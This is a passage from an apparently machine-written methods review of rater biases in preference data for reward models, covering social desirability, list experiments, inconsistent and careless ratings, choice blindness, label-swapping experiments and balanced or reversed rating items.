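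Random assignment also can't help if the prompt changes how people use the scale. In one study, bilingual respondents gave more extreme answers about topics that involved them more. If raters do the same, reward gaps will be wider for topics they care about, whoever does the rating. Nobody appears to have tested this in preference data.

Scores are hardest to correct afterward when groups use the scale differently. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting for extreme response style*, compared two common statistical models in simulations. When groups differed in average extreme responding, the models could reach drastically different conclusions about whether, and by how much, the groups differed in the trait being measured. A developer who gave each group of raters a different kind of prompt would face the same problem, and would do better to have some raters from every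 group score the same answers.

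## Answers that raters feel they ought to approve

Social desirability depends on an answer's content, unlike habits of scale use, so it can affect the reward even when raters only choose between two answers.

### Fooling others and fooling oneself

Someone who falsely tells a pollster that they voted may be lying, or may sincerely believe they did. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished impression management, a deliberate attempt to look good to others, from self-deception, a sincere but flattering view of oneself. He compared scores on several social desirability questionnaires under anonymous and public conditions. Scores rose most in public on the questionnaires that best captured impression management. Paulhus recommended that researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception.

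Suppose a user asks for a crude joke about a politician, and one answer tells it while the other politely declines. A rater who enjoyed the joke might still choose the refusal because a supervisor may check the work. Another rater might choose it because they sincerely think of themselves as above such jokes. Removing the supervisor would probably change only the first rater's choice.

### A questionnaire for saints and liars

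*A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) introduced the best-known measure of social desirability. The scale has 33 true-or-false statements about conduct that people approve of but rarely manage, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone", or disapprove of but often engage in, such as "I like to gossip at times". Each flattering answer earns a point. The flattering answer is "true" for 18 statements and "false" for 15, so someone who agrees with every statement gets only 18 of the 33 points. Students averaged about 14.

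Crowne and Marlowe wanted to fix a flaw in an earlier social desirability scale, which drew its statements from a psychiatric questionnaire. A student who denied having disturbed sleep scored a point on that scale, even if they slept well. Critics later made the same objection to the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which can't distinguish people who don't gossip from people who only say they don't.

This matters when researchers use the scale to correct other answers. Suppose two people score 25 on it and both say they give generously to charity, but only one of them does. The correction lowers both answers equally, so the generous one now looks less generous than someone who gives the same amount and scored 10.

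McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, questioned the practice of correcting self-reports for social desirability scores. They compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with their spouses' descriptions of them. If the correction removed exaggeration, it should have brought the two descriptions closer together, but it didn't, and for many traits it moved them further apart.

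Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, replied that spouses may flatter too. In their study of 70 couples, both self-descriptions and spouse ratings were susceptible to social desirability, so agreement between spouses is a poor test of the correction. They also pointed out that McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and had no reason to distort their answers. Paid raters are arguably more like job applicants. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees generally scored higher on social desirability scales when applying than three years later, but largely kept their rank order. The scores seem to have reflected both the situation and lasting differences between people.

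*Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) compared people's scores on these scales with how much money they shared in economic games. High scorers should share less than others if they are mostly exaggerating, and more if they are mostly virtuous. Across 41 samples with 8,980 people, the correlation between scores and sharing was close to zero. A mixture of honest and boastful high scorers could produce that result, but the score would still be useless for correcting any one person's answers. Lanz and colleagues advise against using these scales at all.

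Another problem with screening raters this way is that the statements are about the raters' own conduct, not how they judge a text. Dropping high scorers might remove considerate people who really do prefer polite answers.

### What a rater might think they should say

Survey researchers usually know which answer looks good, but in a rating task this is often unclear. A rater might feel that they ought to call a nasty text harmful to avoid seeming to tolerate it. But labelling a text as hate speech also accuses its author of something serious. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which tests AI annotators, treats that label as the socially undesirable one. If raters feel both pressures, their average rating could stay the same even though many of them are hiding their views.

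When raters choose between two answers, they might feel they ought to prefer one that is polite, stays neutral or refuses the request. Courtesy toward the user could also lead them to favour an answer that agrees with the user. Or they may choose whatever the employer seems to want. Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, can reject work without paying for it, and a rejection counts against the worker when they apply for later tasks, so raters there have good reason to guess what the client wants.

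Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed MTurk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* and kept 148 of 207 responses. Of these respondents, 20.4% said they answer questions about offensive content untruthfully. This is weak evidence of social desirability bias, because the survey listed offensive content among personal questions and some workers may not have been thinking of labelling. Workers' reasons for answering untruthfully also seem to have concerned privacy more than approval. Almost 80% said they would answer untruthfully if a question violated their privacy, and 17.1% if they feared the answer would be used against them.

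Honest differences in belief can look like social desirability. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A rater may therefore be reporting a sincere view whether they flag anti-Black language rarely or often.

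### Following instructions is the job

Suppose the guidelines for the joke task require the chatbot to decline crude jokes about politicians. A rater who loved the joke but chooses the refusal has done the work correctly, because the developer asked whether the answers met a standard. If the developer instead asks raters which answer they would prefer to receive, the same choice hides the rater's preference.

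Both choices produce the same data, so the reward model learns the same thing from either. Under the first set of guidelines, the reward reflects a policy the developer chose. Under the second, it reflects what raters think they should like, which the developer may mistake for what users want.

Real guidelines often mix the two by defining harm in detail and then asking which answer is better overall. Raters have to work out how much their own taste should count. When Huang and colleagues asked what would help with confusing subjective questions, 69.1% of workers wanted to know the question's purpose. Knowing the purpose would help workers apply the right standard, but it would also help those who want to please the client guess which answer to give.

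### What raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict people's choices without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

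The table gives some of the results. Each figure compares an answer's predicted win rates when it has the feature and when the other answer has it. PRISM is a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots about contentious topics, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points |
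| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

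A change of −31 points means that a refusal wins only about 35% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes learned this preference, and it chose correctly on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. When they swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

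Crowdworkers with an employer preferred refusals in HH-RLHF, while visitors to a public website voted against them. This contrast is weak evidence of social desirability bias, because it would look much the same if every rater had been completely honest. The visitors wrote their own prompts, and someone who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one. Part of HH-RLHF was collected specifically to judge harmlessness, so the crowdworkers may have preferred refusals there simply because they were following instructions. The two groups also rated different answers.

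The PRISM results are also hard to interpret. Raters may have preferred neutral language about abortion out of caution, but many people sincerely want a chatbot to be even-handed. If raters were only picking the safest-looking answer, they might also have favoured chatbots that declined to give an opinion, but they disfavoured them.

Movva and colleagues read examples behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. The penalty could easily be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, but 75% of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers caution that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them.

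Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't solve this, because a rater who hides a view when choosing will probably hide it in the explanation too. The explanations do contain information about what raters noticed. In a sample of Community Alignment choices with written explanations, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

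### Watching some raters and not others

A better test would change the social pressure while keeping the answers the same. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on people who rate model answers, by varying anonymity or by using the list experiment described below. Existing data can't easily substitute for one because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, public preference datasets usually lack detailed records of raters' working conditions.

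A developer could randomly tell half the raters that a named supervisor will review each choice, and the other half that their choices are anonymous. If 60% of the monitored raters and 55% of the anonymous ones prefer a refusal over an equally good answer, the reward for refusing would be 0.41 in the monitored dataset and 0.20 in the anonymous one. With 1,000 independent judgments in each group, the margin of error on the 5-point difference would be about 4 points, so the difference would be barely detectable.

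Anonymity has to be believable. Moving a questionnaire from paper to computer doesn't seem to be enough, since *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a set of meta-analyses, found almost no difference in social desirability between the two. A simple web search for a Mechanical Turk worker's ID can reveal their name and photograph, so a promise of anonymity may not convince everyone.

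Monitoring might also make raters read more carefully and notice harm they would otherwise miss. To check, the developer could include arithmetic questions, where neither answer is more respectable. If monitored raters also do better on those, extra effort may explain some of their preference for refusals.

Another approach is to ask raters what most people would prefer. Someone embarrassed to choose the crude joke may be willing to say that others would like it. Suppose 70% of raters choose the refusal for themselves, but only 50% say most people would choose it. Some may be attributing their own hidden preference to others, but people who sincerely see themselves as more principled than average would answer the same way. This question therefore can't separate impression management from self-deception, although comparing the answers with anonymous choices would help.

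### The list experiment

The list experiment lets people report a view without revealing it to the researcher. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) cites earlier uses of the method to study voter turnout and cocaine use. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) explains the method and applies it to language models.

Here is how it could work with the joke. After reading both answers, half the raters, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee this morning". They report how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "I would rather get the answer with the joke". Suppose the average count is 1.9 with four statements and 2.3 with five. The fifth statement adds 1 to the count of each person who prefers the joke and 0 to everyone else's, so the difference between the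 averages is the share who prefer it:

2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, or 40%

If only 25% choose the joke when asked directly, about 15% of raters seem to be hiding their preference. This calculation assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. The harmless statements also need to mix likely and unlikely ones, because a rater who agrees with all four and prefers the joke would have to report a count of 5, which would reveal their preference.

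A longer list alone might lead people to report a higher number. Chupilkin checked for this by adding an obviously false statement, that the Sun rises in the west, and found that it didn't raise the models' counts. A test on raters could include the same check.

The method needs many raters because the counts vary for reasons unrelated to the joke. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 raters, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% estimate runs from about 28% to 52%. Halving its width would take four times as many raters.

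Even a precise estimate wouldn't provide labels for a reward model. A rater who reports 2 on the longer list might have counted two harmless statements, or one harmless statement and the joke. The developer learns how many raters prefer the joke but not which ones, so they can't record a "chosen" answer for any individual rater.

The group rate could still correct the reward for that kind of pair. The refusal leads by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, based on the direct choices, and by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, based on the list experiment. But the confidence interval for the corrected gap runs from 0.94 in favour of the refusal to 0.08 in favour of the joke, and the developer would need a separate experiment for each kind of pair.

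## Careless answers and absent opinions

Response styles affect how raters express a judgment, but sometimes raters have formed little judgment because they barely read the answers or have no view about them.

### Saving effort and having no view

The psychologist Jon Krosnick brought the idea of satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer to save effort, into survey research in 1991. He described a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, people go through every step of answering, but carelessly. A rater in a slight hurry, for example, might read both sourdough answers without checking whether a weak starter can flatten a loaf. In the strong form, people skip the recalling and weighing and pick an option that looks reasonable, as a rater in a great hurry might do by choosing whichever answer has bullet points.

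In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people surveyed had answered political questions on which they had no opinion. When surveys asked the same people the same questions again, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly with their earlier ones. Survey researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

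More time or better pay may help a rater who satisfices, but neither can create a preference the rater doesn't have. Suppose two answers give the same sourdough advice, one in numbered steps and the other in a paragraph. A careful rater may have no preference but must still choose one if the screen has no tie option. Raters had no consistent preference in more than half of the NVIDIA pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

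Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

### One person, similar items, different scores

The researchers searched two datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the score. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

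Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items rated by the same person. They used a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They required at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

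By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant greeted a model with "Hello" and scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of geocaching both 89 and 15.

Raters may have had good reason for some of the differences counted in both rates. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers. The PluriHarms ratings all come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps on its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. Their classification implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers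 expected.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The 56% figure seems to come from a much wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, 55% of which were inconsistent. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so most of those pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, which a rater can reasonably score differently.

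The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Raters scored the two wordings within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across raters, the two wordings averaged 80 and 65. A model trained on these ratings could learn that difference in averages because it is tied to the text.

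### What the greeting shows

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly replies to greetings, thanks and simple factual questions. They called another 14 constructed preferences, judgments that people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out. One participant gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

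This classification depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also examined only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how often people gave identical answers similar scores.

They describe these as ratings on separate occasions, but PRISM's design allows another explanation, which is original to this reference. After the opening turn, participants saw two new answers from the same model at every turn, and a model may well reply to a greeting in the same words twice. Both scores would then come from the same screen. Participants rated the two answers before choosing one to continue with, so they might have given identical replies different scores to mark a choice. Across PRISM, chosen answers averaged 81.7 and the rest 54.1, according to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation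 for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026). Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, four include a score of exactly 50, which could mean the participant never moved the slider.

This can't fully explain the greeting, because three scores for one model's reply require at least two screens. But it suggests that some of the 44 cases are due more to the screen than to the rater having no opinion.

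The effect on a reward model depends on the training objective. A Bradley-Terry model always gives two identical answers the same reward, so it learns nothing from a choice between them. A model trained with squared error on scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a polite greeting would learn to predict their mean, about 53.

### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters don't scatter around the same average as everyone else. If they did, a developer could correct for them with more data. In PluriHarms, a rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their mean harm rating, so less consistent raters tended to be more permissive.

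This result doesn't use the 15-point threshold. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept each combination of rater and theme with at least five prompts. They then calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

A value of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts.

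Raters can get a high value without contradicting themselves, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30, without reading further, would get a perfect 0.

How raters use the scale could also produce part of the correlation. If a rater scores nearly everything close to 100, the scores can't vary much. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for this if all the scores are compressed equally, but not if the limit at 100 compresses scores on some themes more than others.

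Suppose three grave themes each have prompts that deserve scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and one mild theme has prompts that deserve 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. An accurate rater gives exactly those scores, and a stricter rater adds 30 points to each, capped at 100. Neither rater contradicts themselves. The accurate rater has a mean score of 60 and an average inconsistency of 0.48, while the stricter rater has a mean of 85.5 and an average inconsistency of 0.37. The stricter rater looks more consistent only because most of the grave prompts get a score of 100.

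This objection is also original to this reference, and Ghafouri and colleagues' appendices don't address it. One appendix replaces the 15-point threshold with each rater's own typical variation, which lowers the inconsistency rate in a wider set of PluriHarms pairs from 37% to 31%. That check measures how common inconsistency is, not whether it leans in one direction. We don't know how much of the −0.65 comes from the ceiling, and if the themes were mostly mild, the distortion would run the other way. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would measure inconsistency in a way that doesn't depend on how much the prompts differ.

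The practical effect also seems smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The 13-point shift in mean ratings is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure for reversed verdicts comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The first count is 11.3% of the prompts and the two together are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change with a random half of the raters, which would show how much of the effect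 is chance.

### Swapping a choice after the click

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed one answer, stated that the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

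Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unnoticed, or at least unreported, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 21% of swaps, the participant's reason described the answer they had rejected. One person chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When it was swapped for one that mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, they praised the substitute as specific and accurate.

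Participants who missed the swap didn't remember or check which text they had picked, but their original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary rating system would have stored the original click correctly. Some participants evidently remembered something, because 34.5% of the reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though they reported no swap. Wu also acknowledges that the page showed only one answer, while professional rating screens often keep both in view.

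To test the original choices, a researcher would have to show the same people the same pair again later, without telling them what they had picked. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. But they were not the people who had made those labels, and the two groups may have stable preferences that differ.

The result applies more directly to developers who check quality by asking raters for written reasons. A rater can write a plausible reason for an answer they didn't prefer, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice was careful.

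### How much carelessness a reward model hides

Wu also trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one.

Swapping a label is worse than clicking at random, because a random click still picks the right answer half the time. Swapping 10% of labels therefore has the same effect as replacing 20% of judgments with random clicks. On this basis, the smaller model's reward gap would halve if about a third of judgments were random clicks, and the larger model's would halve at about two thirds.

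The table gives the smaller model's results on test pairs whose labels Wu left unchanged. The last column is the share of test pairs on which the model's preferred answer differed from that of the model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share of random clicks | Fall in accuracy | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 20% |
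| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy falls slowly because it measures only which answer ranks higher. If raters prefer an answer 73% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels reduces its share to 59%, so it still ranks higher. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss a lot of careless rating.

Mistakes on close pairs did more damage than mistakes on clear ones. Wu ranked the pairs by reward gap and swapped the labels on either the 30% with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. This is a worst case, though, because Wu reversed every close pair, and raters who can't tell two answers apart would still get about half of them right.

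Wu then used the smaller models for best-of-N selection. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest among up to 64 candidates. Wu then scored these selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. As the share of swapped labels grew, the benefit of choosing from more candidates shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. Yet the rewards that each corrupted model gave its own selections kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those rewards would see steady improvement. Because the final scores came from a reward model and not from people, the result doesn't show how much worse people would have found the answers.

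### How low effort can favour some answers

Wu's random swaps don't favour any kind of answer, but real low effort probably does, because it is easier to notice that an answer is long or sounds confident than to check its facts. Suppose 70% of judgments are careful, and the other 30% come from people who skim and pick the more confident answer 70% of the time. Between two equally good answers, the more confident one wins 56% of comparisons and gains a reward bonus of 0.24.

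*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early study that found this kind of error. The researchers instructed language models of the time to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up online, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
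|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained more errors, but crowdworkers reported fewer. The sample had only about 60 answers in each style, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Separate raters judging overall quality also tended to score assertive answers higher, with a correlation of 0.68. They preferred longer answers too, up to the length at which repetition became a problem.

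Ordinary attention checks would not have caught this. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer written for a different prompt, and raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Noticing that an answer is off topic takes much less effort than checking its facts. This weakens one of Ghafouri and colleagues' arguments, that inattention can't fully explain inconsistent ratings because people who pass attention checks also rate inconsistently.

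Even random mistakes by raters can strengthen the correlation between an answer's length and its reward. In Wu's smaller model, it rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. One possible reason is that length is easier to learn than quality when the labels are unreliable.

### Fatigue and distress

Working conditions could also bias ratings in one direction, as in the earlier example of stressed raters who favour comforting answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this only as a hypothesis, because the evidence that data work can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

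They describe two ways that distress could reach preference data. People may move between moderation and preference work for the same contractor and bring the strain with them, or the preference task itself may include prompts about abuse or suicide. If strain carries over from moderation, a rater's choices should depend on their earlier assignments. If it comes from the preference task, their choices should drift within a session after a run of distressing prompts. The hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable over time once the analysis accounts for topic, model version and instructions.

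Hiring more people from the same workplace might do little to reveal such a shift. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1. Together, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

One response is that existing statistical methods can handle these problems. A developer can extend the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty, then weight the labels accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that absent opinions, constructed preferences and confusing screens need different treatment, which one noise model with extra parameters doesn't provide. They add that standard noise models perform poorly when errors lean in one direction.

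The point about direction is the weaker part of their reply, because a model can give each rater a personal bonus for a feature such as confident tone, as the c_j term in the earlier equation does. Such a model has no special difficulty with absent opinions either. Someone who clicks at random between two greetings pulls the reward gap toward zero, which is the correct gap when a rater has no preference.

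Constructed preferences are harder to handle. If raters judge a request differently when its wording changes, but the developer uses only one wording, the data look the same as they would if the preferences were stable. No noise model can separate the two cases without further judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a preference that varies with context can still be worth learning, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

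They suggest collecting some of the missing information by repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank the other raters. If a rater repeats their own choice 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

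Repeats also can't detect a consistent shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer would agree with themselves every time.

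## Balanced and reversed questions

Repeating a question can't expose a consistent habit, so survey researchers often add a reversed item, which is worded so that agreeing with it means the opposite of agreeing with the original. Someone who agrees both that they are talkative and that they are quiet is probably showing a habit of agreeing. A balanced scale has equal numbers of regular and reversed items, so acquiescence raises the score on half of them and lowers it on the rest.

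### How a balanced scale removes acquiescence

Suppose a rater sees the statement "This answer is clear" and later "This answer is confusing", each with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The rater's true view is 3 on both, but acquiescence adds a point each time, so they answer 4 twice. The developer reverses the second answer by subtracting it from 6, which gives 2, and then averages 4 and 2 to get 3, the true view. The developer can also calculate the effect of acquiescence from the raw answers. They would add up to 6 without acquiescence but add up to 8 with it, and half of the difference is the 1 point added to each answer.

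If t is the true view and a is the acquiescence, the first answer is t + a and the second is (6 − t) + a. Solving for each gives:

true view = (first + 6 − second) / 2

acquiescence = (first + second − 6) / 2

This works only if acquiescence is equal on both items, the statements are true opposites and the scale has room for the extra points. The table shows what happens to some imaginary raters when these conditions hold and when they don't.

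| Rater | True view of clarity | "Clear" | "Confusing" | Estimated view | Estimated acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to both answers | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Adds 1 to the first answer only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds 1 to both, but the scale stops at 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Thinks an answer can be neither clear nor confusing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Doesn't notice that the second item is reversed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

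The rater in the last row has no habit of agreeing and finds the answer perfectly clear, but the formula scores them as neutral and strongly acquiescent.

### Problems with reversed items

Such mistakes are common in questionnaires. Steinmann (2024), in *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items*, reviews studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly. The reversed items may have exposed careless respondents, or they may have caused errors by confusing careful readers with double negatives. Steinmann finds some support for both explanations. In 38 countries, fourth-graders answered inconsistently more often than eighth-graders, which suggests weaker reading skills rather than carelessness, since younger children are probably more diligent with questionnaires. Paid raters read better than fourth-graders, but those working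 in a second language might make similar mistakes.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the writer reverses an item. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *Misresponse to survey questions*, distinguish mistakes on three kinds of item: those that run against the rest of the scale, those that contain a negation and those built on an opposite concept. "This answer isn't clear" uses a negation, while "This answer is confusing" uses an opposite. According to the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, simple negations are more likely to cause confusion, and Steinmann recommends that writers who do reverse items use unambiguous opposites.

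Reversed items can also make one quality look like two. Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If some people agree with everything, their answers weaken the link between regular and reversed items, and the analysis may find a spurious second factor. *Reversed Item Bias* (Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert) describes how this can make positive and negative self-esteem look like separate qualities. A developer who reverses half the items in a rubric might likewise conclude that clarity and confusion are separate qualities, and reward each one.

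Weijters and colleagues also examined where the inconsistency comes from, using a self-esteem scale with 306 British adults and an optimism scale with 595 Americans. Inconsistency between regular and reversed items accounted for about 9% of the variance in answers in the first study and 8% in the second. In the American study, acquiescence in the strict sense, a tendency to agree with unrelated statements, explained only about 1% of the variance, and failing an attention check explained even less. Acquiescence scores from a balanced scale may therefore mostly reflect something else.

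Item order mattered in the British study. After the researchers accounted for general acquiescence, inconsistency made up about 16% of the variance when the reversed items followed a block of regular ones, 7% when the two kinds alternated and 4% when unrelated questions separated them. But separating the items added random error, and the American study found no clear effect of order. A rubric usually shows its items together, so alternating regular and reversed items seems safer.

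A balanced scale doesn't remove confirmation bias, the habit of looking for reasons to say yes. A rater who first reads "This answer is clear" may still have the clear passages in mind when rating the next item, which is about confusion. If this raises their view of the answer's clarity from 3 to 3.5, both ratings reflect the higher view, and the balanced average is 3.5 instead of 3. British respondents reported self-esteem about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale when a reversed item came first, but American respondents' optimism scores showed no such effect. Randomising which item comes first would make the shifts offset each other across raters.

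Researchers disagree about whether to use reversed items. In *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) studied 700 people's answers to a fatigue questionnaire and argue that reversing items is probably never a good way to address response bias. Weijters and colleagues counter that the biases remain when all items point the same way, and researchers can no longer detect them. A developer can give each wording to half the raters, as Hill and Roberts did in their political surveys, so that no rater has to notice a change of direction. The developer can still correct the average for acquiescence, but can't estimate any one rater's acquiescence.

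### Swapping the order of the answers

The simplest counterpart in a rating task is to show a pair of answers in both orders, which measures raters' preference for a position. In the earlier example, pooling both orders shrank a true gap of 1 logit to 0.80, but a developer who recorded the order can recover the true gap. The log-odds of choosing the better answer were 2 when it came first and 0 when it came second. The true gap is their average, which is 1, and the position preference is half their difference, which is also 1.

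Randomising the order of the two answers requires no extra judgments, but measuring one rater's position preference takes many, and a rater who sees the same pair twice may remember their first choice. Swapping the order also can't cancel a habit tied to the text, such as favouring long answers, because an answer's length doesn't change with its position.

### Asking which answer is worse

A developer could ask half the raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse. Comparing the two groups shows how much raters are drawn to one answer regardless of which question they are asked. Say 73% of raters pick answer A as better, and 50% of a similar group pick it as worse. The log-odds of picking A are then about 1 and 0. Half the difference, 0.5, is A's lead in quality. Half the sum, also 0.5, is the pull toward A under either question, perhaps because it is longer and more noticeable.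 If every rater had been asked which answer is better, A's estimated lead would have been 1.

This reversal can therefore cancel some text-related habits that order swapping leaves in place. Raters' preferences still affect the labels, because a rater who thinks longer answers are better will pick the shorter one as worse. User-agreement bias remains for the same reason.

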